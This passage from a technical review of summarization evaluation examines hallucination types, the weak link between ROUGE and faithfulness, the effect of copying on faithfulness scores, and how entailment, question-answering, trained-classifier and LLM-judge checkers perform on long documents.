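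*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides unsupported content by where it comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. Output D contains one, because its "two" is the number of cracked piers. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the source. The two divisions don't match exactly, since "five months" would contradict the source with a number from outside it.

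A program that flagged numbers missing from the source would catch "five" but not "two". It would also reject some faithful summaries. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentioned three fugitives, although the article never stated how many there were.

Faithfulness also differs from truth, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. Summaries that add true information missing from the article are harder to judge. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues reports that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith as their candidate for mayor of London. The reference summary and one system's summary both give the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but is not in the article. The researchers consider such additions acceptable if they are true and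 improve the summary, but note that the field has not agreed on this.

Papers use the word "factuality" for both ideas. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean faithfulness, or agreement with the source.

### How often readers found unsupported content

Maynez and colleagues took 500 random articles from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For each article they collected the reference summary and one summary from each of four systems, 2,500 summaries in all. Three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that the article didn't support. A summary counted as unfaithful if there was at least one word that all three had marked.

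| Writer | ROUGE-L | Misuses source material | Adds outside material | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 23.76 | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 25.80 | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 24.65 | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 31.27 | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists (references) | – | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

BertS2S, the only one of the four models built on a pretrained language model, had both the best ROUGE score and the fewest unfaithful summaries. But PtGen, See and colleagues' pointer-generator, had the lowest ROUGE-L and came second on faithfulness. For individual summaries, the Spearman correlation between faithfulness and ROUGE was between 0.16 and 0.20. BERTScore reached only 0.19, so comparing meanings instead of words doesn't help much if the summary is still compared with the reference. A model that estimated whether the article supported the summary reached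 0.43.

More than three-quarters of the references also contained something unsupported. Each reference is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the source, so any detail that appears only in that sentence is unsupported. The researchers assumed that the journalists' additions were true, but they checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against the article, Wikipedia and web search results. Only 7.8% of BertS2S's summaries were unfaithful but true, or about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries. The systems had learned from the references to add details, but most of what they added was wrong.

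These error rates come from old models and an unusual dataset, so they don't show how often current models make mistakes. The weak correlation with ROUGE also appears outside XSum. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) collected human judgments of summary sentences from both XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They left out sentences copied from the source in one piece, since these were very likely to be faithful. On the remaining 748 CNN/DailyMail sentences, ROUGE-L against the reference correlated with faithfulness at 0.13. On 286 XSum sentences, the correlation was 0.05 or less and not statistically significant.

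They also calculated ROUGE-L between each sentence and the source. Its correlation with faithfulness was 0.13 or 0.16 on CNN/DailyMail, depending on the coefficient, and slightly negative on XSum. With the copied sentences removed, neither kind of overlap predicted faithfulness well.

These figures are for individual sentences, so they don't conflict with SummEval's tau of 0.53 between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness, which compares system averages.

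### Why a false statement costs so little

A false negation can leave every matching word in place, unlike the wrong number in output D, which removes one. Suppose an output reads "The bridge will not close for nine months after engineers found cracks." The added "not" reverses the main point, but all 11 words of the reference still appear in order. ROUGE-L is 2 × 11 ÷ 23, or 0.96, higher than output D's 0.91.

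Swapping two names can lower the ROUGE score even less. "The council sued the builder" and "The builder sued the council" contain the same words, so either would get a perfect ROUGE-1 score against the other.

The summaries of the Goldsmith article contain much worse errors. The pointer-generator's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and stated that he had already become mayor. Its ROUGE-1 was 45.7, far above the system's average of 30.0. Many of its words, such as "London" and "mayor", would fit almost any summary of the story.

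When a reference contains details that the source does not support, summaries that repeat those details also score higher. One summary from a system based on an early GPT model matched the reference on the unsupported year "2016", a match that a faithful summary would have missed by leaving the year out. The system's summary also invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin who wanted to become Labour's candidate, yet its ROUGE-1 score was 42.4, nearly double the system's average.

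When a system is trained on only part of a long document, even an accurate human summary can contain facts missing from the system's input. Dreyer and colleagues trained two versions of BART on Multi-News, a dataset that pairs groups of news articles with summaries by professional editors. One version received at most 500 words of each group and the other at most 800. The editors had summarized the full articles, so the 500-word version was trained more often on summaries containing facts missing from its input. Readers judged 66.5% of its sentences faithful, compared with 73.5% for the 800-word version, but their ROUGE-L scores were almost the same, at 45.5 and 45.8. The 500-word version also copied less, which explains part of the gap in faithfulness, but the researchers estimated that it would still be 4.5 points behind at an equal level of copying. A system trained on shortened versions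 of long reports could also learn to produce unsupported statements.

Some recent work still confuses overlap with faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ROUGE and BERTScore as faithfulness metrics, although it describes both as comparisons with a reference. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), another survey, warns that text with high overlap may still be factually wrong.

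### Copying makes a system look more faithful

A measure of faithfulness has the opposite weakness, because a system can score well on it by copying. As Maynez and colleagues point out, an article always supports its own first sentence. A system that returned only that sentence would be perfectly faithful, even if it covered little of the article.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the effect of copying by making one model copy more or less as it wrote. For each passage of *f* words that a possible summary shared with the source, they multiplied the summary's probability by

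2^(−*f*² ÷ *h*²)

where a smaller *h* means a stronger penalty. With *h* = 4, a copied passage of four words halves the probability and one of eight words divides it by 16. Two separate four-word passages only divide it by four, so the penalty falls mainly on long copied passages. The inverse of the formula rewards copying.

They applied this to a version of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. For each setting, crowdworkers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries.

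| Setting | Fragment density | ROUGE-L | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 28.9 | 37.9 | 94.8% |
| No change | 15.4 | 41.0 | 91.2% |
| Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | 4.6 | 41.5 | 87.0% |
| Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | 2.2 | 39.3 | 76.7% |

Faithfulness fell steadily as copying decreased, while ROUGE-L changed little and not always in the same direction. The mild penalty gave the best ROUGE-L but made the summaries less faithful than those of the unchanged model. The most faithful setting had the worst ROUGE-L. Someone choosing a setting by ROUGE alone would have unknowingly accepted more errors.

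Copying doesn't explain every difference in faithfulness between systems. The study also tested an older model called BottomUp, which used about as much new wording as BART on CNN/DailyMail. Only 67.3% of BottomUp's sentences were faithful, compared with 91.2% of BART's.

To account for copying, the paper proposes a combined score in which faithfulness counts twice as much as new wording:

adjusted score = (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness) ÷ 3

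Abstractiveness here is a percentage that rises as fewer of the summary's words and phrases match the source. The weights in the adjusted score are a matter of taste and can produce odd results. In the table, the model with the strong penalty scores 74.7 and the unchanged model scores 66.7, even though the strong penalty leads to more than twice as many unfaithful sentences. Few readers of a medical or legal summary would accept that many more unfaithful sentences in return for less copying.

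### Comparing systems at equal levels of copying

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, avoid choosing weights by asking how faithful an ordinary system would be if it copied the same amount. One of their tests used Gigaword, a dataset in which a system writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the training examples by the fragment coverage of their references and divide them into four groups.
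2. Train a separate copy of BART on each group, which produces four models that copy different amounts.
3. Have three people judge the faithfulness of each of 200 summaries per model.
4. Plot each model's faithfulness against its coverage and join the points to form a curve.

The four models were 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2% faithful, at coverages of 0.50, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.87. These four points form a curve, and a new method improves on ordinary training only if it lies above that curve. The last column of the table gives the curve's faithfulness at each system's coverage, interpolated linearly between the two nearest points.

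| System | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 0.76 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 0.80 | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training with DAE | 0.78 | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 0.65 | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation ignores the training examples that a model predicts worst, since many of those contain unsupported details. The DAE method trains only on the words that DAE, a learned faithfulness checker, marks as supported. Both were three to four points more faithful than BART trained on all the examples, but both also copied more, and neither rose above the curve. They fell slightly below it, but with only 200 summaries per system, that could easily be chance, so the result suggests a lack of improvement rather than harm. On WikiHow, a dataset of instructions, the DAE method rose above the curve but loss truncation did not.

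The selector, the researchers' own method, takes a summary from each of the four models and picks the one with the most new wording that a learned checker still accepts as faithful. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than ordinary BART's and copied much less. When the researchers selected summaries using human judgments instead of a checker, 98% were faithful at a coverage of 0.64. That figure is an upper limit, because they used the same judgments to select and score the summaries, but it suggests that a summary can often be reworded without adding errors.

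The same question applies to many reported gains in faithfulness. Aralikatte and colleagues changed two models to focus on the topics of the source, and an automatic classifier rated slightly more of their summaries as faithful. The share of summary words found in the source also rose for both models, from 71.1% to 72.5% and from 73.8% to 74.3%. Without a curve like Ladhak's, it is hard to know whether the models made fewer mistakes when rewording or reworded less.

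The method would need changes for long documents, where fragment coverage is nearly always high. Density or the copied share of trigrams would separate the models better. The references also need to vary in how much they copy, or the four groups will produce similar models.

### Learned checkers that respond to copying

Researchers often replace human judges with learned checkers, models trained to predict whether the source supports a summary. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested DAE and another checker, FactCC, on the SummEval ratings. The paper reports how closely each checker's scores followed the human ratings of faithfulness, and how closely they followed fragment density.

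| Checker | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Both checkers' scores matched density much more closely than they matched human ratings. Density matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, although density does not measure whether a statement is correct.

This might not matter if more copying always meant fewer errors. The researchers therefore also counted how often each measure ranked the more faithful system in a pair higher. They repeated the count for systems that reworded well, meaning those that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and that had a density below 30.

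| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of faithful systems that reword |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Random guessing would pick the right system 50% of the time, so all three existing measures did worse than chance within the second group. To build the last checker in the table, the researchers trained a second component to guess a summary's density from the checker's internal state, and adjusted the checker to make those guesses fail. This checker did better on both counts, but 59% is still not much above chance, and the second group contains only some of the 16 systems.

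Durmus and colleagues found that length can mislead a learned metric too, though they showed this in dialogue rather than summarization. On one set of conversations, the metric USL-H correlated about as strongly with the length of a chatbot's reply (0.51) as with human ratings of the reply's quality (0.50). Developers could detect such problems early by reporting these correlations for every new metric, as *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) does for length, coverage and density.

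More recent checkers share some of these weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six of them, mostly on summaries by large language models. They first trained a simple classifier to predict faithfulness from surface features such as word overlap. All six checkers did best on the summaries the classifier got right with high confidence, and worse where the surface features were misleading.

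They then took summaries with known errors and either corrected the error or left it in and added random sentences from the source. For four of the six checkers, adding sentences often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. This is partly reasonable if a score represents the share of a summary that the source supports, since the source supports every copied sentence. But it means that a long summary with a serious error can still score well if 20 copied sentences are added to it.

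The same four checkers also gave higher scores to summaries that ended with the words "the document discusses", which add no information. Adding a longer phrase of this kind to a statement about the release of the PlayStation 4 raised one checker's score from 0.33 to 0.76.

GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers simply asked to rate each summary, was much harder to mislead in this way, but it sometimes confused faithfulness with truth. In one test, the source was a Wikipedia article altered to contain a false claim. GPT-4o-mini rated a true summary that contradicted the article higher than a false one that agreed with it in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. Current models are far more capable, so these rates may have changed, but any checker that has a lot of knowledge about a subject could make the same mistake.

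### Copied sentences that mislead

Copied text can be unfaithful if the pieces don't belong together. Durmus, He and Diab quote a summary that reads "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." The article reported the death of a woman who was *born* on that date. Both halves of the sentence are copied from the source, so its fragment coverage is 1.00 and its density is 5.2.

Copying whole sentences prevents this kind of error but not all others. Output B, "Engineers had found cracks in two of its piers," is an exact copy, but a reader who hasn't seen the source can't tell what "its" refers to. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) found at least one such problem in 30.3% of 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems had made from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles.

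| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "it" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word has nothing clear to refer to | 15.4% |
| A connecting word or fragment creates a false link | 1.1% |
| A connecting word or fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The summary misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article said that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave their trash behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect it. A summary left out the sentences about trash, so it gave the climbers' failure as the reason for the expedition.

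Only the first and third problems, which affected at most 5% of the summaries, make a summary state or imply something the source doesn't support. The others mostly leave the reader confused or with a wrong impression, and a stricter definition of unfaithfulness would exclude them. The 30.3% therefore can't be compared with the error rates for abstractive systems.

Existing metrics mostly missed these problems. ROUGE-2 had almost no correlation with the number of problems in a summary, and FactCC and DAE did little better. Both FactCC and DAE check sentences or smaller units separately, so they can easily miss an error that arises only when two correct sentences are next to each other. BERTScore had the highest correlation of the existing metrics, at 0.37. The researchers' own metric, ExtEval, reached 0.54 by checking specifically for unclear references, broken connections and changes in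 tone.

The two systems that chose passages to maximize ROUGE against the reference had the most problems. They often took sentences from the middle of an article without the context that explained them. Lead-3 had the fewest problems because it takes the first three sentences of an article, which already belong together. That method is rarely useful for long reports, because an extractive summary of a long report has to join sentences from distant passages. Zhang and colleagues also checked 23 summaries of medical papers from PubMed, built from passages chosen to maximize ROUGE, and found nine problems of the first four kinds.

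## Checking a summary's statements against a long document

To check whether a source supports a statement, researchers use models that take both texts as input, because counting shared words can't establish this. The main options are entailment models, question answering, classifiers trained on human ratings, and general language models used as judges. Researchers first developed most of these methods on short news articles, but checking a statement against a 9,000-word report also requires finding the evidence in it.

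### Entailment models

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would also accept the second. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *PrefixNLI* that an entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the first entails the second. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Many models also estimate the probability that the two texts contradict each other.

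SummaC, introduced in 2022, scores every summary sentence against every source sentence. Its simpler version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages the results. For example, with a three-sentence source and a two-sentence summary, the first summary sentence might score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the second 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so the summary gets 0.6. Another version, SummaC-Conv, learns from examples how to combine the scores.

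Sentence scores show which statement lacks support, but they can be too low when the evidence is spread across several source sentences. The reference in the bridge example is "The bridge will close for nine months after engineers found cracks." The source gives the closure in its first sentence, the cracks in its second and the nine months in its third. No single source sentence supports the whole statement, so SummaC could give this accurate summary a low score.

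MiniCheck (2024) checks whether a whole passage supports a sentence. A small version has 770 million parameters, and a version with 7 billion takes up to 32,000 tokens of input. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes MiniCheck's performance as close to GPT-4's at a fraction of the cost.

Small entailment models need little compute. *Faithful by Design* (2026) ran one on a local machine to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary's score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. SummaC compares every summary sentence with every source sentence, so it needs more compute as either text gets longer. A 20-sentence summary of a 400-sentence source needs 8,000 comparisons.

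### Question answering

A second method turns a summary into questions and compares the answers in the two texts. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use a language model for the first two of these steps:

1. Write 4 to 10 questions about the summary, with the summary's answers.
2. Answer the same questions from the source alone, or reply that it has no answer.
3. Measure the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale from 0 to 1.
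4. Replace similarities of 0.6 or less with 0, then average over the questions.

The program also lists the answers that disagree, so a person can see what may be wrong.

Comparing the answers with ROUGE brings back the weaknesses of word overlap. A model asked how long the bridge will close might answer "two months" from output D and "nine months" from the source. Their ROUGE-1 score is 0.5, so the program correctly counts a mismatch. But "for two months" and "for nine months" score 0.67, so the program misses the error. If asked what the engineers found, the model might answer "cracks" from the summary and "cracks in two of its piers" from the source. These score only 0.29, so the program counts a correct statement as an error. Nguyen and colleagues also tried comparing the answers' meanings, but this matched human ratings less well than word overlap did on most of their datasets.

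A few questions also cover only part of a long summary. If a summary makes 40 statements and one is false, questions about 10 randomly chosen statements have a one in four chance of covering the false one.

The same program estimates main-idea coverage by generating 6 to 12 questions about the source and counting how many the summary answers. It doesn't check whether those answers are right, so output D would get credit for stating how long the closure lasts. Three people checked 450 questions and found that 98% could be answered from the source, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. In one of every eight cases where the model found no answer in a text, the text did contain one.

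These values are Kendall's tau between several question-answering metrics and human ratings of faithfulness. *LongSumEval* compared answers using ROUGE-1 here. QuestEval and SummaQA are older metrics.

| Metric | SummEval (news) | arXiv | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongSumEval*, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| *LongSumEval*, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
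| QuestEval | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| SummaQA | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.09 |

All four did worse on the long documents, and none was very useful on government reports. The best faithfulness result cited in the introduction to *LongSumEval*, 0.683, comes from SummEval's short news articles. The long-document figures are uncertain because each is based on only 12 systems and 17 documents.

Nguyen and colleagues also had a model revise summaries using the list of mismatched answers. Among summaries that first scored low for faithfulness, scores rose by 28% to 47%. But the same checker supplied the corrections and graded the results, and summaries selected for low scores tend to score higher on a second measurement anyway.

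The method takes more compute than a small entailment model because a language model has to read the full source, write questions and answer them.

### Classifiers trained on human ratings

A classifier can also learn directly from people's judgments. *SEAHORSE*, the collection of 96,000 rated summaries, covers news and how-to articles in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Eight models generated most of the summaries, and the rest were the human-written references. Raters answered six questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". They saw only the summary for the first three questions and both the summary and the article for the last three.

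For each question, the researchers trained a separate copy of mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. Each copy takes an article and a summary as input and predicts the rater's answer. The table gives the agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Question about the summary | Agreement between raters | Classifier's correlation with ratings |
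|---|---|---|
| Can the rater understand it? | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Is it free of unnecessary repetition? | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Is it grammatical? | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Does the article support everything in it? | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Does it capture the main ideas? | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Is it a concise account of the article? | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Repetition was by far the easiest quality to judge, for both people and the classifier. Raters disagreed more about faithfulness and main ideas, which limits how well any classifier can predict their answers. The faithfulness classifier still did better than an entailment model (0.43) and much better than ROUGE-L between the summary and the article (0.13).

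The ratings also reflect copying. The researchers used two versions of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. They gave one a single example summary and trained the other further on each dataset.

| Writer | Opening copied from the article | Faithful | Captures main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM with one example | 14% | 71% | 57% |
| PaLM with further training | 1% | 69% | 71% |
| Human-written references | 0% | 54% | 68% |

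The first column counts summaries whose first fifth exactly matched the beginning of the article. PaLM given one example copied the most and had the highest faithfulness rating of all nine writers, but it captured the main ideas less often than the version with further training. A developer who selects summaries by the faithfulness classifier alone may therefore choose copied introductions.

Collecting the ratings is expensive, but running the trained classifier takes no more compute than running any other model of its size. The classifier gives one score per summary and doesn't show where an error is. Its training articles were short, although Meta later used SEAHORSE scores on long documents.

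### Language models as judges

The most flexible checker is a general language model instructed to rate a summary. It needs no special training, can read a long source in one pass and can explain its score.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each model received the article, the summary, a definition of one quality and a description of each score from 1 to 5. To get a rating, the researchers multiplied each score by the probability the model gave it, added the results and rounded the sum. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.3 for 4 and 0.5 for 5 add up to 4.3 after weighting, so the rating is 4.

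On 320 SummEval summaries, Krippendorff's alpha for agreement with the experts on faithfulness was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. For fluency it was −0.42 and −0.11, worse than chance. The researchers suspect that their instructions contributed, because the instructions called for text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. For Qwen, this raised agreement on faithfulness to 0.69, so the activations contained useful information that the model's rating didn't reflect. For Gemma, agreement fell to 0.56. The training and test sets shared articles and systems, which may have helped the classifiers.

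Haldar and colleagues also list errors that earlier studies found in such judges. When comparing two texts, a judge may choose one because of its position or style, or because the same model wrote it. Judges can also give the same text different scores on different runs.

Another common problem is that a judge rates nearly everything highly. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), a judge gave every system between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness. People gave GPT-5 4.42 and a method that produced shorter summaries 3.98, a difference that the judge's scores did not show.

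Different judges can still agree on a ranking. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared the rankings from three judges and found strong correlations, even for faithfulness, where the systems' scores were close. The choice of judge therefore matters less to the ranking, but judges could also agree because they share a bias.

Judges cost the most to run on long documents, especially if a program sends the full source again for every summary sentence.

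### Finding the evidence in a long source

A checker that can't read a whole document needs a way to select passages from it. Mujahid and colleagues use a common procedure:

1. Convert every sentence of the summary and the source into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, find the *K* source sentences with the most similar numbers.
3. Add the *w* sentences before and after each of them to form a passage.
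4. Score the summary sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.
5. Average these scores over all the summary sentences.

In the bridge example, choosing the middle source sentence with *w* = 1 gives a passage with all three facts. In a long report, the same facts might be in different chapters, so no small window would include them all.

The search can also miss the evidence, in which case even a perfect checker will reject a true statement. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) identified the source sentences that best supported 125 short statements from human-written summaries of science fiction stories. Searching by similarity of meaning put the right sentence among the top ten for 60% of the statements, compared with 46% for ROUGE-1 and 77% for the best method, SuperPAL, a model trained to link summaries to their sources. These summaries use very different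 wording from the stories, so a search should work better on summaries worded more like their source.

Keeping only the highest score across passages makes sense because a statement needs support in only one place. But each extra passage is another chance for a false match. If a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting an unsupported statement on each passage, independently, it has about a 63% chance of accepting it on at least one of 100 passages. Keeping only the highest score also ignores contradictions, such as a correction later in the document.

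Combining the sentence scores is harder. With an average, a summary with 19 supported sentences and one dangerous mistake scores 0.95. Using the lowest score would expose the mistake, but a single wrong rejection by the checker would then fail the whole summary. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, a faithful 20-sentence summary has only a 36% chance of passing.

### Tests against ratings of long summaries

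Koh and colleagues provided the first broad test of these checkers on long documents in 2022. They used their ratings of arXiv and GovReport summaries, for which the annotators had judged each of 4,190 sentences. The share of correct sentences became a summary's faithfulness score. On average, 35% of the arXiv summaries and 81% of the GovReport summaries contained an error. These are the Pearson correlations between several metrics and the human scores:

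| Metric | Method | arXiv | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the source | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | Entailment between sentences | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| FactCC | Trained checker | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| QUAL | Question answering | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FEQA | Question answering | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | Overlap with the reference | −0.16 | −0.08 |

BARTScore averages the log probability that a summarization model gives each word of the summary, based on the source and the words before it. The version in the table was further trained on the same dataset, which took about four days on one graphics card. Without dataset-specific training, its correlation was 0.25 on arXiv and 0.17 on GovReport, worse than SummaC's.

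The question-answering metrics were at a disadvantage because they could process only short texts. The researchers gave them selected source sentences instead of the full document, so a true statement could look unsupported if its evidence wasn't selected. The metrics were also poorly suited to scientific language. Replacing FEQA's language model with one trained on scientific text raised its correlation on arXiv from 0.06 to 0.22.

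The checkers also missed different errors. SummaC was good at detecting wrong names and information from outside the source but poor at detecting false links between sentences, because it checks each sentence separately. BARTScore had the opposite strengths. Averaging their scores raised the correlations to 0.38 and 0.59.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared ways of dividing the source and combining scores. They collected human ratings of 1,020 summaries from eight datasets, whose average source lengths ranged from about 770 to 7,600 words. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

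| How the checker used the source | MiniCheck | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source at once | – | 64.1% |
| Fixed-length pieces, highest score | 59.6% | – |
| Separate documents or sections, highest score | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Separate documents or sections, average score | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Separate documents or sections, lowest score | 56.5% | 57.8% |

MiniCheck worked better when the source was divided at its natural boundaries than when it was cut into equal pieces. It came within a point of GPT-4o and is much cheaper, but on GovReport it reached 55.1%, compared with 61.6% for GPT-4o. Even the best combination was only 14 points better than guessing.

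Wan and colleagues also tested whether the position of the evidence affects GPT-4o's judgments. They rearranged the documents or sections so that those most relevant to the summary came first, in the middle or last. Accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points on one dataset. Across the five datasets they could rearrange, it averaged 63.3% with the relevant material first, 61.7% in the middle and 63.1% last. The gap is small and the pattern differed between datasets, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o handles material in the middle worse. But the results show that reordering a source can change a judgment. The researchers therefore recommend checking each document separately and keeping the highest score.

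The same study used MiniCheck to examine summaries by GPT-4o and several older or smaller models. On some datasets, the summaries were most faithful to the beginning and end of the input and least faithful to the middle. Asking a model to focus on a particular part helped moderately. Summarizing in stages, by merging partial summaries or updating one summary repeatedly, reduced faithfulness. MiniCheck's accuracy is low, so small differences in these results are hard to trust.

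### Newer models and much longer sources

Few tests use source documents as long as those current models can read. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) notes that the longest document in RAGTruth, a common benchmark for unsupported statements, has only 2,632 tokens. Documents in the paper's own test set average about 17,500 tokens, but the statements to be checked come from answers to questions, not summaries.

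*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests how well models check summaries of Chinese and English fiction against sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an invented event. Some errors occurred in ordinary model-written summaries, and the researchers had other models insert the rest into human-written ones. The commercial checkers were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three DeepSeek models (V3, R1 and V4-Flash). The open checkers were InternLM2.5-20B, GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

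The researchers placed the summary before or after the source, asked for step-by-step reasoning, searched for relevant passages, trained models on similar examples and combined three models' answers by vote. They conclude that the task is still hard for the models they tested. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so accuracy on this benchmark may not carry over to ordinary summaries.

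### Changing the wording without changing the meaning

Instead of using human ratings, Mujahid and colleagues tested whether checkers give the same score to summaries that mean the same thing. They took 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers, with sources averaging 6,131 to 14,652 tokens. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, and six checkers scored every version. These are the average scores for the legal summaries in five of the eight versions:

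| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

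AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores dropped by more than a quarter when only the wording changed. MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed after paraphrasing or shortening. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source raised the scores of the other four checkers, much as Ramprasad and Wallace found with short documents.

GPT-4o was told to add negations to the summaries without changing their meaning, but many of its rewrites did change it. For example, one original states that a certain kind of neural network has been developed to solve problems where the governing equations are known. The rewrite states that such networks "have not been developed" for problems where nothing is known about the equations. An entailment model classified between 54% and 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with at most 5% for any other kind of rewrite. The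 researchers argue that checking single sentences exaggerates this problem, and they treat the large score drops for negated summaries as failures. But the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval may often have been correct. AlignScore's rise from 0.18 to 0.20 on the stories after negation looks more like a real failure.

The other rewrites are a fairer test of consistency, but a consistent checker isn't necessarily accurate, since one that scored every summary 0.5 would be perfectly consistent.

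MiniCheck's scores also depended on which passages it saw. In the study's main test, where it could read the whole document, it gave the original legal summaries an average of 0.84. The average fell to 0.47 when it saw only selected source sentences, then rose to 0.53 with one neighboring sentence added on each side and 0.60 with two. People wrote these summaries from the full judgments, so missing evidence is the most likely reason for the low scores.

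Broad statements caused a similar problem. Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar each summary sentence was to the source as a whole. In the legal and fiction datasets, the checkers generally gave lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of the source, probably because the evidence for them was scattered. For the computer science papers, many checkers gave such sentences higher scores. Those summaries drew on several papers, which may have repeated the same point, so one passage was more often enough to support a sentence.

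### How reliable the human ratings are

A checker's measured accuracy depends on the human ratings it is compared with, and people also find long summaries hard to judge. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73% had no human evaluation of the summaries. Most of the rest had raters judge a whole summary at once.

The researchers compared rating whole summaries with asking raters whether the source supports each short unit, often a clause, and then averaging the answers. Both methods covered the same 120 summaries of stories and medical papers, with three raters each. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 with whole-summary ratings to 6.8 with unit ratings for the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. The whole-summary ratings for the stories came from an earlier study with different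 raters, which may explain some of the improvement on the stories.

More consistent ratings also make tests of checkers more precise. For the medical papers, the uncertainty in a metric's correlation with human ratings fell from about 0.35 to 0.15 with the same number of summaries.

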